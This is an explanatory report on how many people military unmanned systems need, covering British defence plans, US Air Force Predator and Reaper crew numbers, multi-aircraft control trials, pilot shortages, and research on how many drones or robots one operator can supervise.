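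Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "20-40-40" mix for the Army, according to Army Technology, a trade news site. Crewed platforms would make up 20 percent and control another 40 percent that are reusable, such as drones that survive repeated missions. The last 40 percent would be "consumables", including shells, missiles and one-way drones. If the percentages count platforms, each crewed one would control two reusable ones. That is far fewer than a swarm of 80, but the crew of an armoured vehicle or helicopter already has a demanding job, and the 2016 trials suggest that it would stop supervising the drones when it came under fire.

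The mix also sorts machines by how readily the Army can lose them. The Royal Air Force does the same with its "autonomous collaborative platforms", unmanned aircraft that work with other crewed or unmanned ones. The glossary in the UK Ministry of Defence's drone strategy divides these into disposable, attritable and survivable tiers. "Attritable" means that the force expects the aircraft to survive but can accept its loss. The tiers help with budgets but are a poor guide to staffing. A cheap one-way drone steered by camera can take up all of its operator's attention, while an expensive aircraft may fly most of its route by itself. The Pentagon's four levels of autonomy had faults, but they did describe how work was divided between people and machines.

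The investment plan extends this pairing of crewed and unmanned systems to all three services. By 2030 the UK Ministry of Defence intends to have up to 24 armed drones that operate alongside the Army's Apache attack helicopters, and to be flying a demonstrator of a jet-powered drone that would accompany fighters. At sea it plans unmanned missile and radar vessels, with a new type of warship as the "central brain" that connects and controls them. If the crews direct these machines themselves, they will have to supervise them while also flying a helicopter or fighting a ship, whereas a Reaper crew sits in a control station and manages one aircraft.

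### More machines without a smaller force

British planners expected automation to reduce staffing mainly in offices and headquarters. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence described its command posts as static, vulnerable and heavily staffed. It expected software that sorted and analysed information to make them smaller and reduce the need to borrow extra staff for deployments. It considered tasks with clear rules and measures the best candidates for automation, even if people found them mentally hard. The ministry also warned against automating whatever was possible and leaving people the rest, which it thought would produce cheap but less resilient and less effective systems.

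On the battlefield, the planners wanted to add machines without a proportional increase in people. A force can do this with the same staff, so a higher ratio of machines to people does not in itself cut any posts. Some new posts would also be hard to fill. The ministry described a chronic shortage of people who could develop AI systems and noted that large technology firms were buying whole companies to secure such experts, at an average of $5 million to $10 million per expert. A headquarters might therefore need fewer clerks while the ministry struggled to afford AI specialists.

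In the 2024 strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence said unmanned systems would benefit people by reducing risk and freeing personnel for essential tasks that only humans can do. It did not say how many people the systems would free or from which jobs. Its case study suggests that some of the work moves to other people. To keep British-supplied drones useful in Ukraine, the ministry and its suppliers provided round-the-clock support and made hundreds of changes to software and hardware. This took parallel teams of developers and trials engineers, as well as native Ukrainian speakers.

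The investment plan is clearest about personnel numbers, which are set to rise. The UK Ministry of Defence intends to spend more than £5 billion on autonomous systems over four years while expanding the regular forces, and aims to have an Army of 76,000 regulars in the period from 2030 to 2035. It reported that more people had joined than left the Royal Navy since January 2025, the RAF since October 2025 and the Army since April 2026. Its argument for autonomy in the plan emphasises mass, lethality, speed and low cost.

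British ministers presented drones as an addition to a growing force, whereas the Pentagon in 2013 made lower manpower a requirement for new unmanned systems. Ministers could have argued instead that drones would help Britain manage with fewer recruits, since its forces are short of people. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house of Parliament, notes that the 2025 review found weaknesses in recruitment and retention, and that the longer trend in trained strength is still downward despite some recent improvement.

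Whether the British approach saves any operators will depend on which drones replace which crewed systems. The Army will begin retiring its Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters in 2027, and the ministry lists two drone projects among the investments that offset its helicopter retirements. The Army will then need fewer Wildcat crews but more people to control and maintain the drones and interpret their data. The ministry budgets for most workforce costs separately from equipment, so the £5 billion is not the full cost of running the new systems and does not indicate how many people they will need.

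### Training in the plans and in the Army

In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence treated training as a way to learn what teams of people and machines could do, as well as a way to prepare them. It wanted live and simulated exercises in which real users faced opponents who thought for themselves. Users would discover a system's critical limits, and developers would collect data on both the machine and the people. The machine could then adapt to the individuals it worked with. Headquarters staff would also practise fallback methods for when the software or network failed.

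This is a better answer to the problem of teaming than the Pentagon's 2017 assurance that training would overcome it, because the British planners expected exercises to change the machine too. But a system that adapts to one operator may behave differently for the next, and the ministry also wanted a wide variety of operators to draw on the same pool of machines. The planners did not discuss how to reconcile these two aims.

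The drone strategy has nothing comparable. Under its innovation objective, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to use the ingenuity of its personnel and set up controlled areas for developing and refining systems, but it did not commit to training operators. This omission matters more because the ministry wanted to develop drones quickly. If developers modify a drone every few weeks, its controls and weaknesses can change after the operator finishes training.

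Training has nevertheless gone ahead. *Unshackling Training with Drones in the Army*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a British Army "drone academy" that gives basic instruction on drones flown by live video. The academy teaches across many units rather than in one school. Another Army centre teaches the tactical use of strike drones. Recruits to the courses must pass a test of basic drone skills, which they can learn in their own time, so the test tends to select motivated people. RUSI judges the Army's progress important but uneven. The strategy is therefore a poor guide to the training soldiers receive.

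In the investment plan, the UK Ministry of Defence connects training more closely with operations. It is setting up an Uncrewed Systems Taskforce to work on real military problems and field equipment in "weeks not years". Over time this could lead to a new kind of combat team that practises fighting with drones and against them. The ministry will also use 2,700 square kilometres of its training area at Suffield in Canada for unmanned systems, though the stated purpose is testing, evaluation and faster delivery. A large range is useful to operators only if the tests involve ordinary crews, because a developer's pilots may manage controls that a newly trained soldier cannot.

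### Who is responsible for the operator

The UK Ministry of Defence's concept note comes close to making human factors a requirement. The ministry wanted assessors to determine how effectively a force design used people's mental and physical abilities, and it proposed the force's ability to act quickly and adapt to change as evidence of a good design. But it set no threshold and named no office to apply the test. The ministry divides the work of building a military capability into nine "lines of development", which include personnel, training and equipment. The fit between a person and a machine involves all three, so the manager of each line could reasonably leave it to another.

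In 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence created a governance system for unmanned systems with six areas of work:

- research and development
- analysis of operations, equipment and the market
- digital, integration and security standards
- test and evaluation
- policy, regulation and risk
- industrial principles and commercial agility

Human factors could fit into several of the six areas, most obviously testing, but the ministry did not assign them to any. Yet its glossary defines an uncrewed system as the vehicle, its network and "all equipment and personnel necessary to control it", so the six areas are supposed to govern those personnel too.

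Army Technology reports that the 2025 review recommended a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre, with an initial capability by February 2026. The centre opened in Swindon in June 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*. Its £310 million budget and central position make it the natural owner of common controls and displays. In the investment plan, the UK Ministry of Defence gives it authority over common standards, open architectures, data frameworks and assurance models, and a leading role in regulation. The published remit would allow a common standard that specifies how a drone reports a fault to its operator, or one that specifies only how it sends data to another computer.

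A strategy can omit human factors while work on them continues elsewhere. Britain has separate human factors standards for defence equipment, and the Ministry of Defence and the services kept working on human-machine teams after 2018. In February 2022 the ministry's Future Capability Group issued a notice to potential suppliers, *Human Machine Teaming* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2022). The British Army (2022) titled its approach to robotics "Generating Human-Machine Teams" and credited its Personnel Directorate as a contributor. *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), a note that appeared three months after the drone strategy, considered how such teams reach decisions. It was part of a series that supported the ministry's planning for future command.

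These documents show that other countries are paying attention to operators, but not that this has produced results. A notice to suppliers announces a possible purchase, and a concept paper does not bind the people who write contracts. The RAF's strategy for autonomous collaborative platforms goes somewhat further. It reports that operational analysis found integration with the crewed force to be fundamental, along with autonomy, certification and cost, and it directs the RAF's research and experiments towards the military use of autonomy. An aircraft can meet a technical standard for integration by exchanging data with a fighter, but someone must also be responsible for testing whether the fighter's pilot can use that data while flying.

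## How many people an unmanned aircraft needs

Most of these plans forecast that unmanned systems will need fewer people in future, but few state how many they need now. The US Air Force is the best case to examine because it has flown large drones around the clock since the 2000s and planned their crews by the combat air patrol (CAP). According to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical patrol has four Reapers or Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, and 108 people. Of these, 49 work in the control centre in the United States and 59 at an airfield near the area of operations. General Atomics, which makes both aircraft, helped fund the brief.

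### One patrol around the clock

A continuous patrol needs a pilot for 168 hours a week, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Four or five pilots could cover these if each worked five shifts a week and never took leave, but the Air Force plans for ten pilots and ten sensor operators for each patrol. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Pentagon by a serving Air Force officer, explains that the ratio allows for leave, days off, administrative duties and professional courses. Even ten may be too few, as Norton mentions an Air Force manpower study that reportedly supported the crews' claim that each patrol needed more people.

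Launch and recovery adds three pilots and three sensor operators. A forward team does this work because the satellite link to the cockpit in Nevada has a round-trip delay of about half a second, too long for a pilot to land the aircraft by hand. The team keeps one pilot and one sensor operator on standby throughout the mission, in case the aircraft has to return early or a replacement has to take off. CSIS points out that at least two pilots and two sensor operators are therefore on duty at any moment to keep one aircraft over its target.

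Taking the crew out of the aircraft also removed a limit on the length of the flight. An ordinary aircraft has to bring its crew home when they get tired. A Predator or Reaper can stay up for 16 hours or more while one crew after another takes over the controls. The Air Force wanted this endurance, and it needs crews working in shifts to get it.

More than half of the 108 people are maintainers, who must work where the aircraft is. Their number is easy to underestimate because many have been contractors, who do not count towards the size of the Air Force. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) reported that contractors did 75 percent of the flight-line maintenance on Air Combat Command's Predators and Reapers, and all of it for the special operations command.

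The 108 also leave out the analysts who study the video. The 2009 planners estimated how many airmen the whole drone force would need to reach its goal of 50 Predator and Reaper patrols and a few by the Global Hawk, a larger high-altitude surveillance drone:

| Job | Airmen needed |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | about 5,500 |
| Processing and analysing video and other intelligence | about 5,300 |
| Pilots | about 1,650 |
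| Sensor operators | about 1,440 |
| Mission intelligence coordinators | about 900 |

These jobs add up to nearly 14,800 people, only about one in nine of them pilots. That is roughly 250 to 280 people per patrol, depending on how many Global Hawk patrols are counted.

CSIS argues that the analysts should not count against unmanned aircraft, because the same camera on a crewed aircraft would produce the same footage to study. That is fair when the two aircraft fly the same hours, but drones fly many more, and the Air Force also planned to give them cameras that could watch more places at once. The head of its drone task force set out these plans in a July 2009 briefing (Mathewson, in *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*). A Predator could watch one spot at a time. Mathewson expected a new wide-area sensor to let each Reaper watch 13 spots, and a later version 65. A patrol with that sensor might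 need no more pilots than before, but its analysts would have far more footage to study.

### Eleven pilots a patrol, or twenty-seven

Official counts of pilots per patrol differ by more than a factor of two. In its FY2011-2036 roadmap, the Department of Defense reported that the Air Force needed 1,750 pilots to maintain 65 patrols, or about 27 per patrol. Mathewson counted 570 pilots for 50 patrols, or about 11 per patrol. The two figures are two years apart, but growth in the force does not explain the gap, because the Flight Plan of May 2009 already gave a figure close to the higher one.

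| Source | Pilots | Patrols | Pilots per patrol | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, May 2009 | about 1,650 | 50 Predator and Reaper, 3 to 9 Global Hawk | 28 to 31 | Pilots for the whole force of medium and large drones |
| Mathewson, July 2009 | 570 | 50 Reaper | 11 | Ten pilots for each patrol, plus 70 for seven aircraft in transit |
| Department of Defense, 2011 | 1,750 | 65 | 27 | Active-duty, National Guard and Reserve pilots |

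Mathewson's figure counts seats for the pilots who fly the patrols and those who fly aircraft to and from them, but it has no separate line for launch and recovery, instructors, test pilots or staff officers. The higher figures cover a whole workforce. The roadmap does not break down its 1,750 pilots, but a Pentagon manpower report from about the same time, reposted by the blog femalefaust (2012), included operational, test and training needs in the requirement for December 2011.

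With ten pilots in the United States and three at the forward airfield for each patrol, 65 patrols would need roughly 845 pilots, which leaves about 900 of the higher figure beyond the patrols themselves. Some of these may have flown the Global Hawk, which according to Norton has 15 pilots per patrol instead of ten. Reserve units also need more people for the same work, because most of their members are part-time. Norton describes a typical reserve squadron as having 56 positions for three patrols, 41 of them part-time. These figures are apparently for each crew role, which would mean almost 19 pilots per patrol. Test, training and supervision probably account for most of the rest.

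The ten pilots in the seats are the starting point for estimating how many would be free if one person flew two aircraft, and the 27 are the starting point for estimating how many the Air Force must recruit and keep. A plan that halves the ten does not halve the 27, because the service still needs instructors, test pilots and commanders.

### One pilot for four Predators

The Air Force tried to reduce the number of pilots with a system called multi-aircraft control. It built the control station and used it in war. Testers first flew two Predators from one station over southern Nevada on 12 and 13 September 2005, then four on the next two days, according to the US Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. The commander of the test unit said that the pilots were impressed with the interface and the situational awareness it gave them.

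The station became operational in March 2006, and the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron flew its first combat mission with it over Iraq. Dumboski (2006) reports in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* that one pilot could engage a target with one Predator while the other three flew near stationary targets. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator. Pilots trained on the job, starting with one or two aircraft. They had moved up to three by July 2006 and expected to reach four by January 2007.

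When all four Predators were in use, the system reduced the number of people at the controls from eight to five. One pilot replaced four, but each aircraft kept its own sensor operator. The system did not reduce the number of maintainers or analysts.

Three years later, one crew per aircraft was still normal. SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009) reported that General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, called it "a very Neanderthal way of operating" at a forum in May 2009. In the Flight Plan he signed that month, the Air Force acknowledged that operators could control only one aircraft at a time, although crews had by then flown thousands of combat hours with the multi-aircraft stations.

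In the Flight Plan, the US Air Force proposed to have an improved version in service by the summer of 2010 by upgrading the existing stations and converting the last seven to ten off the production line. One pilot and four sensor operators would control up to four aircraft in "benign operations". The planners expected transit flights to need up to 40 percent fewer operators, and perhaps to gain some spare capacity for quiet missions. They also predicted that multi-aircraft control and autonomy would overcome many of the drone force's staffing problems. The proposal depended on funding that the service had not yet committed.

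Mathewson was more ambitious two months later and put numbers on the savings:

| | Existing system, 2011 | Multi-aircraft control, 2012 | Multi-aircraft control with half the patrols automated, no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots flying patrols | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Pilots flying aircraft in transit | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilots monitoring automated patrols | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total for 50 patrols | 570 | 250 | 150 |
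| Saving | | 56% | 74% |

The briefing lists the last saving as 64 percent, but its totals give 74 percent. In the 2012 column, each station would handle two patrols and one aircraft in transit, with the fourth place kept for a surge in demand, so pilots would not always be flying four aircraft. Fifty patrols would then need 25 stations and, at ten pilots per station, 250 pilots.

The briefing makes a bolder assumption about automated patrols, that each pilot on duty can monitor about ten aircraft. By its rule, filling one seat around the clock takes ten pilots, so 25 monitoring pilots would fill two and a half seats and watch 25 patrols. Mathewson compared this to container ports, where four people operate one crane by hand but one person can supervise six automated cranes. A port is fenced and mapped, and its managers know in advance what the cranes will do, but Norton writes that a single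 drone flight can go from routine surveillance to protecting a convoy to firing weapons in support of troops, for several commanders.

### What happened to the plan

The savings had not appeared by 2016, when Norton still recorded ten pilots per patrol, the same ratio that the 2009 briefing had given for the old system. In 2021 CSIS reported that surveillance drones still had one pilot and one sensor operator per aircraft, and recommended that the services let one operator control several aircraft.

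Colonel Brandon Baker, then the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people were still physically flying Predators and Reapers and that this "can't happen in the future". Earlier hopes of controlling several aircraft had centered on the Reaper, but Baker wanted one pilot to be in charge of a fleet of small drones that could largely operate by themselves.

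The official record is clearer about this outcome than about the reasons for it, but the plan itself suggests some likely causes. The plan promised the system only for quiet missions, and a commander cannot be sure which missions will stay quiet. If two of a pilot's four aircraft are needed in a fight, another pilot has to take one of them, so the squadron must keep spare pilots ready and loses part of the saving. This staffing problem would exist even if one person could safely supervise four aircraft.

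Equipment may have mattered too. The Air Force had built the original control stations for the Predator, which it intended to retire by the end of 2018. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it would replace the Predators with Reapers and develop improved control stations for the Reapers. The Air Force's interests had also widened, and its plan for 2013 to 2038 emphasised drones that could operate in defended airspace, where a pilot is less likely to have three aircraft quiet enough to leave alone.

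By 2015, Lieutenant General Robert Otto had suggested that one person could both fly the aircraft and work its sensors on certain missions, if the Air Force redesigned the control station. Stephen Trimble, a journalist interviewed by The World (2015), compared the idea to the cockpit of a single-seat fighter and said the Predator and Reaper needed about 1,000 pilots and 1,000 sensor operators. Otto's proposal would have combined the two jobs but kept one operator for each aircraft, whereas multi-aircraft control would have reduced the number of pilots.

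### Shortages and tired crews

While the US Air Force was planning to need fewer pilots, it did not have enough of them. In May 2009 it was about 100 short of its requirement for medium and large drones, and it expected to need more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. It had staffed its first drone units with experienced pilots from other aircraft, who needed only about three months of extra training, but it admitted in the Flight Plan that it could not keep doing this as the force grew.

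The US Air Force's patrols had increased much faster than its supply of crews. According to Mathewson, the service had 35 patrols in place six months before it was due to have 21. It staffed them by freezing transfers, extending tours of duty, recalling former crew members and mobilising the Air National Guard. Some temporary postings went from 179 days to a full year. It also delayed a weapons school and the expansion of a training unit, which made more pilots available immediately but left fewer trained to relieve them later.

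The crews could not recover the way deployed units do. A squadron sent abroad eventually comes home to rest and train, but drone crews in the United States fight from their home base and go home to their families between shifts. CSIS found that the constant demand left Predator and Reaper crews little time for training, professional education or leave. The ratio of ten pilots per patrol is supposed to allow time for these activities, so a squadron with fewer than ten per patrol has to cut them first.

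The Air Force tried both extra pay and changes in the work. According to RAND, the Pentagon authorised flight pay for drone crews for 2011, equivalent to the flight pay that crews of ordinary aircraft traditionally receive. In December 2015 Air Combat Command announced the results of a study of the drone community that aimed to "normalize operations", according to Design World's *USAF Releases Blueprint for UAV ‘Remote Aircrews’* (2015). In January 2017 the service approved a "combat-to-dwell" policy, which sets aside periods for a unit to train instead of flying combat missions. Such a policy helps the crews, but the service then needs more of them to fly the same number of patrols.

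CSIS cites figures on the shortage from a 2020 Government Accountability Office report. From 2015 to 2019 the Air Force met 95 percent of its target for new drone pilots and 88 percent of its target for new sensor operators. In September 2019, however, 20 percent of the authorised pilot positions and 28 percent of the sensor operator positions were vacant.

A 5 percent shortfall in recruits would not by itself leave a fifth of the pilots' posts empty. Either the Air Force was adding posts faster than it could train people, or experienced crew members were leaving, or both. If the vacancies were evenly spread, a patrol designed for ten pilots and ten sensor operators had only eight pilots and about seven sensor operators. Each pilot would then have had to work a quarter more shifts than planned, and each sensor operator nearly 40 percent more.

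Other remedies changed who operated the aircraft. In the defence law for fiscal 2017, Congress required the Air Force, which had allowed only officers to be pilots, to use a significant number of enlisted operators. The service began training enlisted pilots for the Global Hawk that year, but by 2021 it had not announced plans to train them for the Reaper, which had most of the empty positions. Norton proposed using government civilians for launch, recovery and transit flights, and estimated savings of $25.65 million from launch and recovery over the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan and another $68.3 million from transit. Using civilians would free military pilots for combat, but the aircraft would need as many operators as before.

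The 2019 vacancy figures predate the Reaper's general move to take-off and landing by satellite. They are therefore a poor guide to how many posts are empty today, or to whether the forward pilots freed by that change have filled any of them.

### What automatic landing saved

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that the Air Force was slow to use automation that already worked. The Army's version of the Predator, the Gray Eagle, takes off and lands automatically, and its operators direct it by pointing and clicking on a screen instead of using a stick and throttle. Norton reports that automatic landing reduced the number of launch and recovery operators the Army needs, but does not say by how many.

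The Air Force had intended to follow quickly. In 2009 it planned to demonstrate an automatic Reaper landing in fiscal 2010 and to have a limited landing system in service the next year, if funding was available. In 2021 CSIS was still urging it to fully adopt automatic take-off and landing.

By the brief's figures, a patrol takes 108 people, including three pilots and three sensor operators at the airfield. It would not need those six if the aircraft could taxi, take off and land without a forward crew. The number of pilots would fall from 13 to ten, or by 23 percent, which is a substantial gain for a service with a fifth of its pilot posts empty. But the patrol's total staff would fall by less than 6 percent, because most of the others at the airfield are maintainers.

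By Air Force Reserve Command's comparison, the number of people needed at the airfield falls much further, from between 30 and 150 to eight. The two calculations measure different things. A team of eight can receive an aircraft and send it off again, but somebody still has to do the heavier maintenance, perhaps at a safer base, so the total work may fall by less than the number of people at the airfield.

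Drones also compare well with crewed aircraft in people per hour of surveillance. CSIS found that the military and civilian personnel for one Reaper cost about as much as those for one F-22 fighter. But a Reaper at its peak flew almost 1,500 hours a year, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew between 400 and 800, so its personnel cost much less per flying hour.

The Air Force used this advantage to fly more, and its total staff did not shrink. Its Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in fiscal 2017, about six times as many as all its crewed surveillance aircraft combined. By fiscal 2015 its Global Hawks were flying more than 32,000 hours a year, but the U-2, a crewed spy plane that does similar work at high altitude, was still flying its usual 16,000 to 17,000.

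## How many vehicles one person can supervise

The US Air Force tested one pilot with four Predators in 2005, and in 2009 one of its planners assumed one person could monitor about ten automated patrols. Whether these numbers are realistic depends on how often each vehicle needs attention and for how long. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one operator can control at once, and have a simple way to estimate it from those two quantities.

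### The basic estimate

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore it to that state. Suppose a drone can search an area alone for ten minutes. The operator then takes two minutes to look at what it found, choose the next area and send the order. The drone repeats this cycle every 12 minutes and uses two minutes of the operator's time in each. An operator with no other work could therefore fit six drones into the cycle:

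Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6

Researchers usually write the same formula in a shorter form:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6

The "plus one" is the drone that has the operator's attention while the other five work alone.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, took this formula from earlier research on ground robots. They regard the result as an ideal upper limit. In the example, it assumes that the operator is busy for every second of the 12 minutes and that the drones need help at perfectly spaced moments. In several studies they cite, performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At 70 percent, the operator in the example has 8.4 minutes available in each cycle, which is enough for four drones.

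The formula also helps explain why planners expect so much from autonomy. If better software lets each drone work alone for 20 minutes, the estimate rises from six drones to 11. A better control station can raise it just as much. If the drone stays the same but a clearer display cuts the interaction from two minutes to one, the estimate is also 11.

### Adding the time that vehicles wait

The basic formula does not account for the time a vehicle spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell argue that such waits are common because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. If two drones need help at once, one has to wait. A drone may also wait because the operator has not yet noticed a problem, which can take seconds to minutes. Both overload and boredom can cause this delay.

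Their version adds both delays to the interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example spends an average of one minute in a queue and two minutes in trouble before the operator notices, the estimate becomes 10 ÷ (2 + 1 + 2) + 1, or three. The estimate has halved, even though the drones are as capable as before and the operator takes no longer to help each one. The table shows the effect of changing the delays or the drone's independence, with all times in minutes.

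| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Queue | Delay in noticing | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Queue only | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Queue and delay in noticing | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drone works alone for twice as long | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Drone works alone for twice as long, but the operator checks it less often | 20 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3.2 |

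The last row shows a problem with plans that rely on autonomy alone. An operator whose drone needs attention only every 20 minutes may watch it less closely in between. If the operator then takes six minutes instead of two to notice that the drone needs help, doubling the time it can operate alone adds almost nothing to the number of drones one person can supervise. A reliable alert that removed the delay would raise that number more, even with the original drone.

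The revised formula lowers the number of vehicles one operator can supervise to account for the time vehicles spend waiting for attention. It does this even though the operator is busy with another vehicle during that time, and the formula has already counted that work. If the operator's time were the only limit, waiting would not reduce the number of vehicles, but each would perform badly for longer. Cummings and Mitchell include the wait because they want every vehicle to perform acceptably. They offer the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as a forecast of how many vehicles a particular person could manage.

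Waiting also tends to grow with the number of vehicles, so delays measured with four drones probably underestimate those with eight. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables don't separate the robot's capabilities from the operator's behavior. A short interaction time, for example, might reflect a good vehicle or a fast operator. Perkins also points out that these models cover only one-to-one interaction, not an operator giving one order to a whole group.

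### Where combat departs from the formula

Both formulas apply to vehicles of the same type that work independently. In combat, one event can disrupt all of them. If a new air-defence site forces six drones to change course at the same time, and each new route takes the operator two minutes, the first drone gets help immediately, the sixth waits ten minutes, and the average wait is five minutes. If the drones share information and can divide up the task themselves, the operator may be able to send all six around the threat with one order.

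Demand on operators is also uneven in combat. A mission that averages one request every two minutes may consist of three quiet hours and ten frantic minutes. A commander who uses the average to set the number of drones per operator will therefore have too few operators in the frantic minutes, when mistakes do the most harm. Multi-aircraft control had the same weakness.

The formula also assumes that the operator has no other job. If a pilot needs half the time to fly and fight in a crewed aircraft, only six minutes of the 12-minute cycle are left for drones. The basic estimate then falls from six drones to three, even before accounting for the time drones spend waiting. The remaining time also comes in fragments, at moments the pilot does not choose, so a drone that needs two uninterrupted minutes of attention may not get them.

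### Experiments with one to twelve vehicles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula in a simulator where each participant supervised four identical drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The participant monitored their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, told each drone when to arm and fire. A simulated superior officer also sent questions by text message.

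Twelve people took part. Nine were serving officers or members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones on real missions. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time so that a whole strike would fit into half an hour.

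Three participants used each of four levels of automation:

| Version | Help from the computer |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of target times and arrival times, with the next action due |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them |
| Super-active | The timeline, and automatic arming and firing unless the participant used a 30-second chance to veto it |

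Failure to notice problems caused 63 percent of waiting time in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from the busier session into their formula, estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent. The smallest drop was in the super-active version, where the computer did the most.

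More help did not always improve supervision. Participants with the active version fixated on the computer's suggestions for smoothing out future busy periods. Following a suggestion sometimes solved one conflict and created another. Participants spent so much time on the schedule that they missed current problems. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

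The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. The study may also overstate how long problems went unnoticed. It counted the time when a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing, which would have included time when the participant had seen the problem and was silently thinking about it. Still, noticing problems took up a similar share of the waiting time in all four versions, which suggests that the delay was not caused by one particular display.

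Other simulator studies have produced a wide range of numbers, partly because they defined "control" differently. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) made them easier to compare by dividing control into layers. The innermost layer keeps the aircraft stable in flight, the next steers it along a route and around danger, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. All the studies compared had automated the innermost layer, but they differed in the other two.

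| Vehicles | Route | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Operator decides | Operator decides | 1 |
| Same drones with an autopilot | Computer proposes, operator approves | Operator decides | 2 |
| Same drones with automatic alerts | Operator decides | Computer proposes, operator approves | 2 |
| Drones in a test of automation levels | Computer proposes, or acts unless vetoed | Computer proposes, operator approves | 4 |
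| Combat drones that propose plans | Computer proposes, operator approves | Computer proposes, operator approves | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Computer proposes, operator approves | Computer offers options or one proposal | 5 |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Fully automatic | Computer proposes, or acts unless vetoed | 8 |
| Airliners under air traffic control | Computer acts unless vetoed | Not applicable | 11 |
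| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Fully automatic | Computer proposes, operator approves | 12 |

In the studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared, operators who still had to approve routes and mission decisions could supervise four or five vehicles. They could supervise eight or more only when automation had taken over nearly all the navigation. This supports the planners' belief that autonomy lets one person supervise more vehicles. But the comparison is rough, because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies with other aims, and most of the original researchers had relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

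The highest figure, up to 12 missiles per operator, comes from a 2007 study by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain in which operators redirected Tactical Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators could handle that many because the missiles flew and navigated by themselves, which left only high-level mission decisions. The 70 percent limit on busy time is also based partly on this study.

A high fan-out is easier to achieve with missiles than with reusable drones. A missile makes one fast, one-way flight, so there is little time or fuel for anyone to intervene, and nobody has to plan its landing or next task. When a reusable drone loiters over a battle for hours, its operator has many more decisions to make. The figure for air traffic control is also a poor guide, because every airliner has its own pilots.

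The studies differ on how much authority to give the computer. In the test of automation levels, participants supervised up to four drones, and performance, situation awareness and trust were best when they approved each proposal. Cummings and Mitchell found the smallest loss of capacity with their super-active version, in which the computer acted unless someone vetoed it. But that version automated only arming and firing. Participants still had to replan routes, which may have kept them involved enough to notice other problems.

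An operator may also be able to supervise more vehicles than a commander should assign. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a model, based partly on experiments with people, that penalized fuel use, missed targets and delays. It predicted that performance would drop significantly beyond about five combat drones. The best results came with two to four. An operator may be able to keep a fifth drone in the air, but the other four then get less attention, which can harm the mission.

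### One commander and a hundred robots

All of these studies except the one on air traffic control used vehicles of a single type. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran much larger trials in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET). In six field exercises, research teams took swarms of small flying and wheeled robots into mock towns at Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They belonged to one of the teams, and their evidence comes from the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

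The commander stood in a room with no view of the swarm, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander could order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby. Each vehicle planned its own route and tried to avoid obstacles. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. In terms of the fan-out formula, the commander mostly supervised a handful of groups.

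On the main days of the exercise, the team had roughly 80 to 90 physical vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way as the physical ones. On the day distinguished visitors came, the team set out 91 physical vehicles, and 74 of them went into action in the first 35 minutes. The commander's total reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. This total counts the different vehicles the commander controlled over a shift. Many were on the ground at any given time because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

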